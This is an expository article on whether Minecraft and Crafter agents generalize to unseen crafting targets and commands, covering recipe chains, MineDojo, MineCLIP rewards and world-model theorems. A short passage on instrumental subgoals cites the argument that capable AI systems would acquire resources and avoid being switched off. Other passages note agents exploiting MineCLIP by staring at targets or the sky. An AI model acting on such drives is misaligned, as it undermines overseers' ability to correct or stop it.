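# Generalization of Minecraft agents to unseen crafting targets and creative tasks

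## Crafting targets, creative tasks and the agents that attempt them

Minecraft is a sandbox game from Mojang Studios in which players explore a blocky three-dimensional world, dig up materials, craft tools and other items, and build whatever they like. The game generates new terrain for each world and has no score to maximize and no fixed story. Researchers have made it a standard testbed for artificial agents, which are programs that observe the game and act in it. They usually report how well an agent does on the tasks they built or trained it for. They less often report how it does on targets that were absent from training, such as an item it never made, a structure it never built or an instruction in unfamiliar words. These targets can be exact, like a compass, or loose, like a haunted house, and the way to judge whether the agent succeeded depends on which kind it was given.

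### The recipe graph, worked for a compass

A player starts with no tools and breaks trees into logs by hand. Logs turn into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table, a block that opens a three-by-three grid for larger recipes. The player then progresses by making better pickaxes. A wooden pickaxe mines stone, a stone pickaxe mines iron ore, and an iron pickaxe mines gold and diamond. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) treats this order as the game's central dependency. The order must be followed, because a player who breaks iron ore with a wooden pickaxe gets nothing.

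The recipe graph shows which items and tools a player needs to obtain others. Players call its main line the tech tree, and *VistaWise* (2025) traces that line in twelve steps from the first log to the first diamond. The whole graph is far wider, and *Optimus-2* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts 975 obtainable items in Minecraft 1.16.5.

An item in Minecraft can require materials, which crafting uses up, and a tool or workstation, which the player keeps. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (2023), which describes an agent built around a language model, lists the object, count, material and tool for each item. A wooden pickaxe has three planks and two sticks as its material and a crafting table as its tool. Iron ore requires no material, only a stone pickaxe as its tool.

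Crafting a compass involves both sorts of link. DigMinecraft's *How to make a Compass in Minecraft* gives the recipe as four iron ingots around one pile of redstone dust, a red powder. According to the Minecraft Wiki, redstone ore drops nothing unless the player mines it with an iron pickaxe or better. The chain therefore includes an iron pickaxe, although the pickaxe is not an ingredient of the compass. The following list works backwards from the compass to the first tree, using the smallest amounts that the recipes allow.

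| Item | Amount for one compass | Ingredients (used up) | Tool or workstation (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 3, plus fuel | none | bare hands |
| Planks | 11, plus fuel | logs | none |
| Sticks | 6 | planks | none |
| Crafting table | 1 | 4 planks | none |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Cobblestone | 11 | none | wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
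| Furnace | 1 | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
| Iron ore | 7 | none | stone pickaxe |
| Iron ingot | 7 | 7 iron ore, fuel | furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Redstone dust | 1 | none | iron pickaxe |
| Compass | 1 | 4 iron ingots, 1 redstone dust | crafting table |

Iron appears on two branches here, three ingots for the pickaxe and four for the compass, and an agent has to add them up or make a second trip. Li and colleagues gave two language models the recipe graph and had them write instructions for this very task. The instructions call for 7 iron ore, which is exact, along with 12 cobblestone and a lavish 10 logs. (The same paper's summary of tool levels implies that redstone needs a diamond pickaxe. That is wrong. Of the two language models, GPT-4V correctly named the iron one in its instructions, and GLM-4V named no tool for that step.)

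The length of a crafting chain doesn't reliably predict its difficulty. Li and colleagues count 23 subgoals for a compass, the most of any of their 67 crafting and mining tasks, and 15 for a diamond pickaxe. Yet their agent made the compass in 28% of its attempts and the diamond pickaxe in only 12%. The most likely reason is that diamonds are scarce and deep underground, so much of the work is searching for them, which the recipe graph leaves out.

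An agent could also get a compass without crafting it or ever handling redstone. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a village cartographer's chest in Java Edition has about a 26% chance of containing one, and some villagers sell them for four emeralds.

### Tasks with and without a success test

The usual vocabulary for Minecraft tasks comes from Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, which introduced a simulator, a large collection of Minecraft videos and text, and a benchmark of several thousand tasks. The benchmark divides into programmatic tasks, whose success a program can check from the state of the game, and creative tasks, which have no simple success test. A programmatic task has five parts:

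$$T = (G, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{I}, f_S, f_R)$$

$G$ is the goal in plain English, such as "find material and craft a gold pickaxe". $\mathcal{G}$ is guidance, meaning hints, recipes or advice. For the goal of bringing a pig into the Nether, Minecraft's underworld, the language model GPT-3 supplied four steps that begin with finding a pig and end with pulling it through a portal on a lead. $\mathcal{I}$ sets the initial conditions, namely what the agent carries, the terrain and the weather. The success function $f_S$ takes the current state of the world and returns 1 or 0. The reward function $f_R$ takes the same state and returns a number that a learning agent can use to judge whether it is making progress. This function is optional, and Fan and colleagues wrote one for only a small subset of tasks because good ones are laborious to design.

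For the compass, $G$ would be "craft a compass", $\mathcal{I}$ might be a forest and an empty inventory, and $f_S$ could return 1 as soon as the inventory holds a compass. Under this test, an agent that worked out the crafting chain scores the same as one that repeated a practised sequence or took a compass from a cartographer's chest. The difficulty also depends on the initial conditions. An agent that starts with an iron pickaxe and four iron ingots only has to find redstone and use one recipe, though the stated goal is the same.

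The benchmark has 1,581 programmatic tasks in four categories: surviving for a set number of days, harvesting materials and objects, climbing the tech tree, and combat. Fan and colleagues generated them from templates, varying features such as the terrain, starting inventory and quantity. Two tasks may therefore differ only in where the agent begins, so the task count does not measure the number of separate skills.

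A creative task keeps only the first three parts:

$$T = (G, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{I})$$

No program can check whether an agent has completed a creative task such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", so a person or a model has to judge. Fan and colleagues proposed MineCLIP, a model trained on narrated YouTube videos to score how well a stretch of play matches a sentence. Their list has 1,560 creative tasks. They wrote 216 by hand, including the haunted house and "race by riding a pig". Another 1,042 came from YouTube tutorials, including an automated mining machine and a cactus grown up to the sky. GPT-3 produced the remaining 302 after seeing examples of the others. Some tasks classed as creative, such as finding an ocean or digging a hole, are not creative in the ordinary sense.

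Fan and colleagues recommend making 100 attempts at each task in a starter set of 64 (32 programmatic and 32 creative) and reporting the percentage that succeed. This percentage measures different things for the two kinds of task. For a gold pickaxe, it is the share of attempts that produce the pickaxe, while for a haunted house it is the share that are judged successful.

### Four kinds of agent

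A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent develops this rule by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for its actions and shifting towards those that earn more. Fan and colleagues trained such policies, which take the screen image and a written goal as input, on twelve tasks such as milking a cow and fighting a spider. DreamerV3, a general learning algorithm from 2023, collected diamonds from scratch by the same broad method. A policy trained this way learns about recipes only from the consequences of its own actions.

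A controller is the part of an agent that turns a short-term goal into key presses and mouse movements. Many controllers learn from recorded play. Training shows the network the frames up to some moment, $o_{1:t}$, and often a goal $g$, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ so that it gives a high probability to the action $a_{t+1}$ that the recorded player took next. Formally, it minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(a_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, g).$$

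This is behaviour cloning, which uses no reward. Video PreTraining (VPT) used it to learn keyboard and mouse control from online videos, and STEVE-1 built on VPT to follow short written instructions. The controller learns to continue play as the people in its recordings would have, which works well for chopping a tree but helps less when an item takes twenty steps.

For long crafting chains, a planner, often a language model, breaks the goal into subgoals. Asked for a wooden pickaxe, the planner that Li and colleagues describe lists five: get logs, craft planks, craft a crafting table, craft sticks, craft the pickaxe. It then passes each subgoal to a controller. Other planners write programs instead. *Building Foundation Agents with Internet Knowledge and Large Language Models* (Wang, 2026) describes Voyager, which has GPT-4 write code for one task after another and stores each working program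 in a skill library. For a new task, Voyager retrieves the five most relevant programs. When GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which does not exist, the error message led it to a wooden axe instead. Planners also differ in where they get their recipes. *Ghost in the Minecraft* supplies its planner with recipes and wiki text and instructs it not to rely purely on its own knowledge, whereas other planners depend on recalled knowledge, the facts about Minecraft that a model learned before it was given the task.

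The newest kind of Minecraft agent is the general coding agent, a language model equipped for ordinary software work and then connected to the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four of them into a fresh world and told them in one paragraph to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The researchers provided no curriculum, skill library or advice about the game. The agents wrote their own programs and kept their own notes. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the agents recalled a great deal about Minecraft, so "general" refers to how they were built and doesn't imply that the game was unfamiliar to them.

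### Playing from pixels and playing through code

Controls vary among these agents. Li and colleagues' controller receives a 640 by 360 pixel image twenty times a second and outputs the keys and mouse movements a person would use. It has to recognize ore by its texture, keep the crosshair on a block until it breaks, and find its own way out of a hole.

A code interface removes most of this keyboard and mouse control. Mineflayer, the open-source JavaScript library that both Voyager and the Gemini agents use, lets a program read the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and order actions such as digging a block or crafting an item. In one example from Faldor and colleagues, a program walks to a set of coordinates and mines every iron ore within 16 blocks. The library reports blocks hidden behind solid rock, which human players cannot see, and an added pathfinding module plans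 the walk. The median program in Faldor and colleagues' run lasted 33.5 seconds. A controller playing from pixels at twenty frames a second would make about 670 keyboard and mouse choices in that time.

Suppose one agent, playing from pixels, makes a compass in 30% of attempts, and another, acting through code, does so in 90%. The gap is very weak evidence of which agent plans better. The pixel agent may have had a perfect plan but failed to spot redstone in a dark tunnel, while the code agent may have succeeded with a clumsy plan because it could search for redstone with one line of code. Faldor and colleagues say of their own result that playing from pixels remains much harder.

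Even agents described as working "from pixels" can get extra help. Li and colleagues brighten the night for their agent and let it craft an item with a single action instead of dragging ingredients around a grid with the mouse. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, the agent acts on images, but the planner reads the inventory as text. Comparisons are therefore most reliable when the agent, controls and starting inventory stay the same and only the target changes from a familiar one to a new one.

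The compass is a fair example of such a change. An agent that reliably makes iron pickaxes can already complete most of the steps, but it still has to obtain four more iron ingots, find redstone and use one unfamiliar recipe. The compass therefore tests whether the agent's success carries over to a target it hasn't practised.

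## What counts as unseen, and what planning and routine each predict

Asking an agent to craft a compass would reveal different things depending on what was new to the agent. Researchers use "unseen" for anything from a familiar task in an unfamiliar forest to an item the agent has never made. Some of these changes are too small to show whether an agent is planning or following a routine.

### Grades of novelty

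The example agent has trained on only two items, the iron pickaxe and the wooden shovel. The table lists the changes a tester could make, from mildest to most severe.

| What is new | Example | Can success tell planning from routine? |
|---|---|---|
| World | An iron pickaxe on different terrain | No, because a routine that responds to the screen also works |
| Wording | "Forge a pick out of iron" | No, because this tests understanding of language |
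| Item reachable by practised steps | An iron shovel | Partly, because the agent must recombine steps but the trained routines are close |
| Item needing an unpractised step | A compass | Yes, unless the agent recalls the whole plan from text |
| Structure | A watchtower | Partly, through the way the agent gathers materials |
| Mechanism to be discovered | A block whose behaviour no text describes | Yes, but failure is not evidence against planning |

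Almost every Minecraft evaluation involves a new world. Success there rules out a replay of recorded key presses but little else, since a practised routine can include walking to whichever tree is in view. Agents can still struggle in new conditions, and in *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite with 3,452 basic Minecraft tasks, they did worse as the conditions for a fixed goal became harder.

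Success on many different tasks doesn't show that an agent plans, either. For "mine diamonds", the suite can place diamond ore nearby and give the agent an iron pickaxe. This isolates the skill of mining, as Zheng and colleagues intend, but the agent no longer has to work out how to get the pickaxe and reach the ore.

A held-out item can also be something the agent already makes as a step in a trained routine. If a tester asks the iron-pickaxe agent for a furnace, the agent can run its usual routine and pass as soon as it makes the furnace on the way to the pickaxe. A compass avoids this problem because neither of the two trained routines produces one.

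Some researchers call a task unseen even though the agent receives a worked example of it. In *Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals*, Bian, Mendez and Hadfield (2022) trained an agent in Craft World, a two-dimensional grid where carrying an axe to a tree produces a log and carrying a hammer to the log produces a house. The test tasks differed from the training tasks, but for each one the agent received an expert's run through the same task on another map, and it steered towards a point slightly further along in that run. The method beat the previous best of its kind by about 30%. This is a weaker achievement than zero-shot success, because the expert had already worked out how to reach the goal and the agent had to transfer that solution to a new map.

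A structure has no entry in the recipe graph, so an agent must design a watchtower before it can work out how many planks it needs. If an agent asked for a haunted house builds a stone box it has practised, a lenient judge may accept it, so the agent's preparation is better evidence of planning than the finished building. An agent that counts the blocks in its design and collects them before it starts building is working backwards from the design. When a task depends on an undocumented mechanism, even a perfect planner must experiment before it has anything to work backwards from.

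### Search, lookup and recall

Backward search is one way to carry out means-end reasoning. To obtain a certain amount of an item, the agent:

1. checks whether its inventory already holds enough, and stops if it does;
2. finds the item's entry in the recipe graph;
3. applies the same procedure to every missing ingredient and tool;
4. performs the step that produces the item.

For a compass, the search produces the chain tabulated earlier. If the agent starts with an iron pickaxe, the inventory check removes the whole branch for making one, including the sticks and the two earlier pickaxes. Excluding fuel, the minimum requirements fall from seven iron ore to four, from 11 cobblestone to eight and from three logs to one.

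An agent with a memorized routine instead matches the goal and its surroundings to the nearest case from training and runs the corresponding sequence. A neural network would store these cases across many parameters rather than in a table, but the predicted behavior is the same. When a tester asks for a compass, the agent will probably make an iron pickaxe competently instead. If it already has an iron pickaxe, it will probably chop wood and make the wooden and stone pickaxes again. Its success should also fall as targets become less like the trained ones, even if they require no more steps.

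An agent that uses a language model may recall a plan from text. A model trained on a guide to making compasses may reproduce the guide's steps in order. Recall works for any documented item, even one the agent has never made, so success with a compass wouldn't prove that the agent had worked out the steps itself. Recall fails on items that no text describes, so testing agents on those items, or on altered recipes, can help separate recall from reasoning.

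Recalling a whole plan differs from recalling individual recipes and searching over them. A model that remembers only the recipes still has to work out that the pickaxe and the compass both need iron. Unusual starting inventories help tell the two apart, since few guides explain how to make a compass when the player already has an iron pickaxe and two ingots.

| Test | Backward search | Memorized routine | Plan recalled from text |
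|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe in a new world | Succeeds | Succeeds if it responds to the screen | Succeeds |
| Compass, never practised | Succeeds if the agent has the recipes | Produces a practised item instead | Succeeds |
| Compass, starting with an iron pickaxe and two ingots | Mines two more iron ore | Repeats the pickaxe sequence | Follows the full written list |
| Item that no text describes | Succeeds once the agent learns its recipe | Fails | Fails |

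These predictions assume an agent that uses only planning or only routine, but a real agent can mix the two. For example, it might recall most of a plan and repair the rest by search.

### The effect of chain length

The predictions also assume that the agent can carry out its plan. Let $p$ be the chance that it completes any one step and $n$ the number of steps. If the steps are independent and the agent gets no second tries, it completes the chain with probability

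$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a 10-step chain in 35% of attempts and a 15-step chain in 21%. Comparing a trained 10-step item with a held-out 15-step item would therefore show a drop of 14 percentage points even if novelty had no effect. A held-out item should be compared with a trained item of the same length. If the agent crafts a held-out 10-step item in 21% of attempts and has practised nine of the steps, it must succeed at the new step only about 54% of the time, because $0.9^9 \times 0.54 \approx 0.21$. Novelty then accounts for the drop from 90% to 54% on that step.

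Small samples can hide such a drop. With 30 attempts at each item, the gap between 35% and 21% has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With the 100 attempts that Fan and colleagues recommend, the standard error is about 6 points.

An unseen item should be compared with a trained item that involves similar amounts of searching, digging and danger, because tasks with the same number of steps can differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues' results for the compass (23 subgoals, 28% success) and the diamond pickaxe (15 subgoals, 12%) imply average success rates of about 95% and 87% per subgoal. At the pickaxe's rate per subgoal, the compass would succeed only 4% of the time, so someone extrapolating from the pickaxe might mistake 28% for strong generalization.

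A tester can also shorten the chain by supplying an iron pickaxe, four ingots and a crafting table. Two steps remain, so at 90% per step the agent should succeed in 81% of attempts. This isolates the new part but removes most of the planning, so the shortened test works best alongside attempts from an empty inventory. Recording how each attempt ends also helps. An agent that dies in a cave before it finds iron provides almost no evidence about its plan for redstone, while one that ends up with three iron pickaxes has behaved as the lookup hypothesis predicts.

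### Habit and goal-directed action in animals

Psychologists faced a similar problem in explaining why a rat presses a lever. A hungry rat may press it because pressing brings food that it wants, or because training has tied the press to the sight of the lever. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action as combining knowledge of what the action causes with the value of that outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these a belief and a desire, which lead to the action through practical inference, and psychologists have a test for each.

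Outcome devaluation changes the value of the outcome. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food regardless of whether they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever's food and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats were later tested with the lever but no food, the group with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control group.

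The rats got no food during the test, so they could not learn there that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They had to rely on what they already knew about the lever. The control group rules out the possibility that any new aversion makes rats press less, and Adams and Dickinson confirmed afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Contingency degradation instead changes the causal link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then provides the same food whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed animal presses less, because pressing no longer affects whether it gets food.

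Both tests have counterparts in Minecraft. Changing the goal from an iron pickaxe to a compass without further training resembles devaluation. The pickaxe is no longer valuable in itself, so the agent should make one only to mine the redstone a compass needs. Putting an iron pickaxe in the starting inventory resembles contingency degradation, because the agent has the pickaxe whatever it does. This second parallel is imperfect because a rat learns about the free food through repeated experience, while a network with fixed parameters must infer the change from its inventory. A policy that takes no goal as input cannot pass the devaluation test, since it receives no information about the change of goal.

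Crafting the compass is also more demanding than the lever test. A rat shows goal-directed control by reducing a practised action, pressing the lever, whereas the agent has to put together a sequence of actions it has never completed.

Other animal studies complicate the contrast between habit and goal-directed action. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes rats that learned two action sequences. Neither test changed the individual responses, but the rats performed a sequence less often when its own outcome had lost its value or its link to the behaviour. An agent could similarly chop trees by routine while a planner decides when wood is needed. Testers therefore have to look for planning in the order of the steps as well as in the steps themselves.

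Habit and goal-directed control can also operate together. Pérez and Dickinson's *A theory of actions and habits* models them as two systems whose outputs add up, so an intermediate result need not be evidence for either one alone. Long practice does not guarantee a habit either. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found that actions remained sensitive to their outcomes even after extensive training. A long training run is therefore not in itself evidence that an agent is relying on routine.

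Behaviour that looks like planning can also come from simpler learning. *What can associative learning do for planning?* simulates two studies, one of orangutans and bonobos and one of ravens, in which the animals appeared to plan. The simulated learner learned from experience what value to expect from future states, and it reproduced key patterns in both. A reward-trained Minecraft agent could likewise make an iron pickaxe early because pickaxes have led to reward before. That would look like foresight, but the agent would have no reason to go on to mine redstone.

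### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from direct loops between perception and action. By contrast, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent from a broad class of idealized agents succeeds at enough goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of how its environment works.

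The assumed environment has a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

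The agent takes a goal as input and never randomizes. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. If $n$ is greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ that satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof extracts this estimate using either-or goals. Suppose an action sometimes yields a rare item, and an experimenter asks the agent to take that action 20 times. The agent succeeds if it first steps left and then obtains the item at most $k$ times, or if it first steps right and then obtains it more than $k$ times. A competent agent's first step shows which outcome is more likely. If the true chance is 10%, the best agent steps right when $k$ is 1 and left when $k$ is 2. The switch from right to left implies a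 chance of roughly two in 20.

The bound tightens as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. If an event has a 90% chance and the agent has $\delta = 0.1$, goals of depth 21 determine the probability to within 10 percentage points. If the event has a 1% chance, the same agent's error can exceed 3 points, so its model may be useless for rare events. If an outcome is certain, as when a player combines the right ingredients at a crafting table, the bound is zero.

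Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents, because an agent can be optimal at every goal that concerns only the next step without containing a model of its environment.

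Minecraft doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well, because rock hides ore and a mined ore block doesn't grow back. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose some actions at random. It also shows that the theorem requires competence at only a much smaller family of goals. These results remove two gaps between the theorem and the game, but the theorem still assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state.

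Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show whether an agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that it proves the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A vast lookup table with a good response to every goal would also satisfy the theorem. An observer could reconstruct the environment's rules from the table's entries, although the table never searches. The theorem also assumes that an agent succeeds across a whole family of goals, which is far more than any Minecraft result has shown. Success on a compass, or on the four held-out items on which Voyager succeeded, would not establish that.

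Failure is also hard to interpret. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that universal guarantees of this kind face an obstruction, and instead offers a way to certify an agent's knowledge of particular transitions. It makes no claim about the other transitions, because poor performance there could come from bad planning or from an inaccurate model. An agent that never obtains redstone might wrongly treat a diamond pickaxe as necessary, or it might know which pickaxe it needs but order its steps badly.

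The theorem concerns new goals in an environment with fixed rules. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, including knowledge of causes. A new Minecraft world usually counts as the easier case, since the terrain changes but the rules do not.

### Instrumental subgoals

The iron pickaxe in the compass chain is an instrumental subgoal because a planning agent makes it only to mine redstone. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that capable AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The argument assumes a system that can find ways to reach its goals, including ways nobody taught it. A system that only ran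 routines might still gather resources, but only in situations like those where doing so had helped during training.

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that training by reward strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. He rejects the common assumption that it automatically gives a system the goal of obtaining reward. If he is right, what the system does in an unfamiliar situation depends on which computations it has learned, and these need not include a search for new ways to reach a goal.

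## Agents trained by reward: new targets and new commands

In 2022, Fan and colleagues tested whether a reward-trained agent could follow commands it had not been trained on. They used MineCLIP, their video-text model, for the reward instead of writing a separate reward function for each command.

### How MineCLIP turns a sentence into a reward

MineCLIP was trained on 640,000 YouTube clips, each paired with the words spoken around the same moment. Fan and colleagues chose transcript passages that mention Minecraft's blocks, items or creatures. The model receives 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, which lasts 8 to 16 seconds. One network turns each frame into a vector of 512 numbers, a second combines the 16 vectors into a single vector $z_v$, and a third turns the spoken words into a vector $z_t$. The image and text networks come from CLIP, OpenAI's general model for matching pictures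 with captions, and only their last two layers changed during the Minecraft training.

The training is contrastive, which means that the model learns to tell the right pairing from wrong ones. Given clip $i$ and all the transcripts in a training batch, the model assigns the correct transcript the probability

$$P(t_i \mid v_i)=\frac{\exp(z_{v_i}\cdot z_{t_i}/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(z_{v_i}\cdot z_{t_j}/\lambda)}.$$

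The product $z_v \cdot z_t$ is large when the two vectors point in the same direction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly differences in this product affect the probability. Training raises this probability for every clip, along with the probability of finding the right clip for each transcript.

During play, MineCLIP compares the agent's latest 16 frames with the command and with several other commands. For "shear a sheep", the others might be "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". If $P_G$ is the probability that the frames match the true command $G$, and there are $N$ commands in all, the reward is

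$$r = \max\left(P_G - \tfrac{1}{N},\, 0\right).$$

With four commands, a blind guess has a probability of 0.25. The reward subtracts this baseline from $P_G$, so a frame that matches the command with probability 0.7 earns 0.45, and a frame below 0.25 earns nothing. Agents trained with this reward succeeded in 83.5% of attempts at hunting cows, while agents that received $P_G$ itself as the reward never succeeded.

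An agent looking for a stationary target, such as a portal, could also collect reward by staring at it from a distance. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues rewarded the change in $P_G$ from one step to the next, so the agent earned nothing by staring once the match stopped improving.

The policy receives the current image, the command, the agent's position and direction, the blocks immediately around it and its own previous action. It learns in a loop:

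1. The agent acts, and MineCLIP scores its latest 16 frames.
2. On programmatic tasks, the agent also earns a bonus when the game state confirms success.
3. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and limits how far the policy can shift in one update.
4. At intervals, the policy also trains to imitate its own successful or unusually high-scoring attempts.

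Agents trained with the MineCLIP reward succeeded in 37% of attempts, averaged over eight programmatic tasks. Agents trained with hand-written rewards, which used game data that MineCLIP lacks, succeeded in 45%. Agents given only the success bonus stayed below 1% on six of the eight tasks. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards, but a comparison over eight tasks could easily miss a real difference. On hunting sheep, agents succeeded in 41.9% of attempts with the hand-written reward and 8.1% with MineCLIP.

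None of these tasks involved crafting. The agent could move, look around, attack and use the item in its hand, but it had no crafting action, so no command could have made it craft a compass. MineCLIP would also be a poor guide to a long crafting chain, because sixteen consecutive frames cover less than a second at the game's usual rate and seldom show how far along the chain the agent is.

### Two commands the agent had not practised

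Fan and colleagues next trained a single agent on twelve tasks, the eight programmatic ones and four creative ones such as digging a hole. They then gave it two new commands, "hunt pig" and "harvest spider string". They measured its success before and after brief further training, and compared it with agents trained from scratch on the same budget, about 5% of the total training samples.

| Command | No further training | After further training | From scratch, same budget |
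|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt pig | 1.3% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Harvest spider string | 1.6% | 36.5% | 12.5% |

The same twelve-task agent succeeded in 46.8% of its attempts to hunt cows and 27.0% of its attempts to hunt sheep. Pigs also run away when hit, so hunting them required little beyond the chasing and striking the agent had already practised. Collecting spider string required even less new behaviour, because spiders drop string when they die and the agent won 72.1% of its fights with them. Unless the new task started the agent with much worse equipment, it mostly had to repeat what it already did under a different command.

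By contrast, agents trained on smaller groups of tasks saw their success rates fall by at most a third when the command stayed the same but the terrain, weather and light were new.

The reward model, MineCLIP, evidently handled the new words well enough to guide further training, but the policy did not handle them at all. The words were less new to MineCLIP, which had learned about Minecraft's creatures from thousands of narrated clips, while the policy had learned how to respond to only twelve commands. Earlier training still helped, because the experienced agent learned to hunt pigs while a beginner given the same amount of further training made no progress. The advantage is less certain for spider string, where results varied widely over only three training runs.

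Fan and colleagues say the agent failed at first because it had never interacted with pigs. It may also have learned to leave pigs alone, because in training they placed pigs beside the cows and sheep as distractors and counted an attempt as a failure if the agent acted on the wrong animal. Testing the agent on chickens, which were not among the distractors, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

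Later work also weakens the claim that MineCLIP could handle new words. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained new agents from scratch with the released MineCLIP model as the reward. After a million steps, the agents succeeded in 1.5% of pig hunts and no chicken hunts. Agents trained to hunt chickens tended to look at the sky, apparently because MineCLIP scored that view highly. The researchers then built a reward model whose score rises more reliably as the target fills more of the screen, which usually means the agent is getting closer. Agents trained with this model succeeded in 30.6% of pig hunts and 26.1% of chicken hunts.

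MineCLIP's reward thus gave a beginner little guidance. It was probably enough in the 2022 test because the experienced agent could already chase an animal and only had to learn to do so when given the new command. The success bonus may also have helped.

The pig test provides little evidence about means-end reasoning, since hunting a pig requires no chain of tools. It does show how narrowly a policy can tie a skill to the commands it was trained on. The success rate alone doesn't show what the agent did instead. It may have hunted cows, as it would if it had memorized a routine, or wandered about.

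### New appearances and quantities in Crafter

Minecraft runs slowly and is hard to alter one feature at a time. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on it. Crafter has 22 achievements, which include drinking water, defeating a zombie and making an iron pickaxe, and the hardest is collecting a diamond. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 with each point of health. If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which it unlocks achievement $i$, its score is

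$$S = \exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1.$$

The logarithm gives extra weight to rare successes. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds about 13 times as much to the sum as raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95%. Human experts scored 50.5 and a random agent scored 1.6.

*Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game* (Stanić, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CrafterOOD, a controlled test based on Crafter (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data). Half of the test changes how objects such as trees, cows, stones and zombies look. The researchers drew four versions of each object, trained agents in worlds with only the first version, and tested them in worlds with only the other three.

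A standard PPO agent's score fell from 10.5 in training to 7.3 in the test. The score of an agent with a memory and a larger vision network fell further, from 11.9 to 6.8. Stanić and colleagues also built an agent that divides the image into patches and learns which ones to attend to, and its score fell from 11.1 to 8.0. A small amount of variety in training prevented most of the drop. When each of the three other versions made up 4% of the objects in training, the standard agent's score fell from 10.1 to 9.1, and at 16% each it did not fall.

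The other half of the test changes the number of objects. In the most extreme case, agents trained among roughly 764 trees and 3 zombies, then faced 52 trees and 60 zombies. The standard agent fell from 14.6 to 3.0 and the patch-based agent from 17.8 to 4.9. Much of this drop may be due to the second world being harder for any agent, rather than to poor generalization. Stanić and colleagues trained no agents in the harder world, so we can't separate the two effects.

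The comparison is possible in a milder case, where the patch-based agent trained in a resource-rich world and then moved to the ordinary game. Its score fell from 18.6 to 12.8, but agents of the same design that trained in the ordinary game scored only about 11 there. Training in the resource-rich world therefore prepared the agent slightly better for the ordinary game than training in the ordinary game did.

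All versions of CrafterOOD keep the same 22 achievements, and the agents receive no command. The test therefore measures whether agents can still achieve practised goals when the scenery or supplies change, which is a much milder kind of novelty than a new item.

In a separate experiment by Stanić and colleagues that bears more directly on planning, an agent with no memory unlocked 19 of the 22 achievements within a million steps and 21 with longer training. They suspected that it used the on-screen inventory as a scratchpad, and when they hid the inventory from a similar agent, its score fell from 10.3 to 6.9. A policy can apparently get through much of a crafting chain by reacting to what it holds, mining stone when the inventory shows a wooden pickaxe and looking for diamonds when it shows an iron one.

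This complicates the starting-inventory test for Minecraft agents. If a tester gives such an agent an iron pickaxe, it might skip the earlier tools and go straight for diamonds, which would look like planning. Asking it for a compass would still distinguish this behavior from planning.

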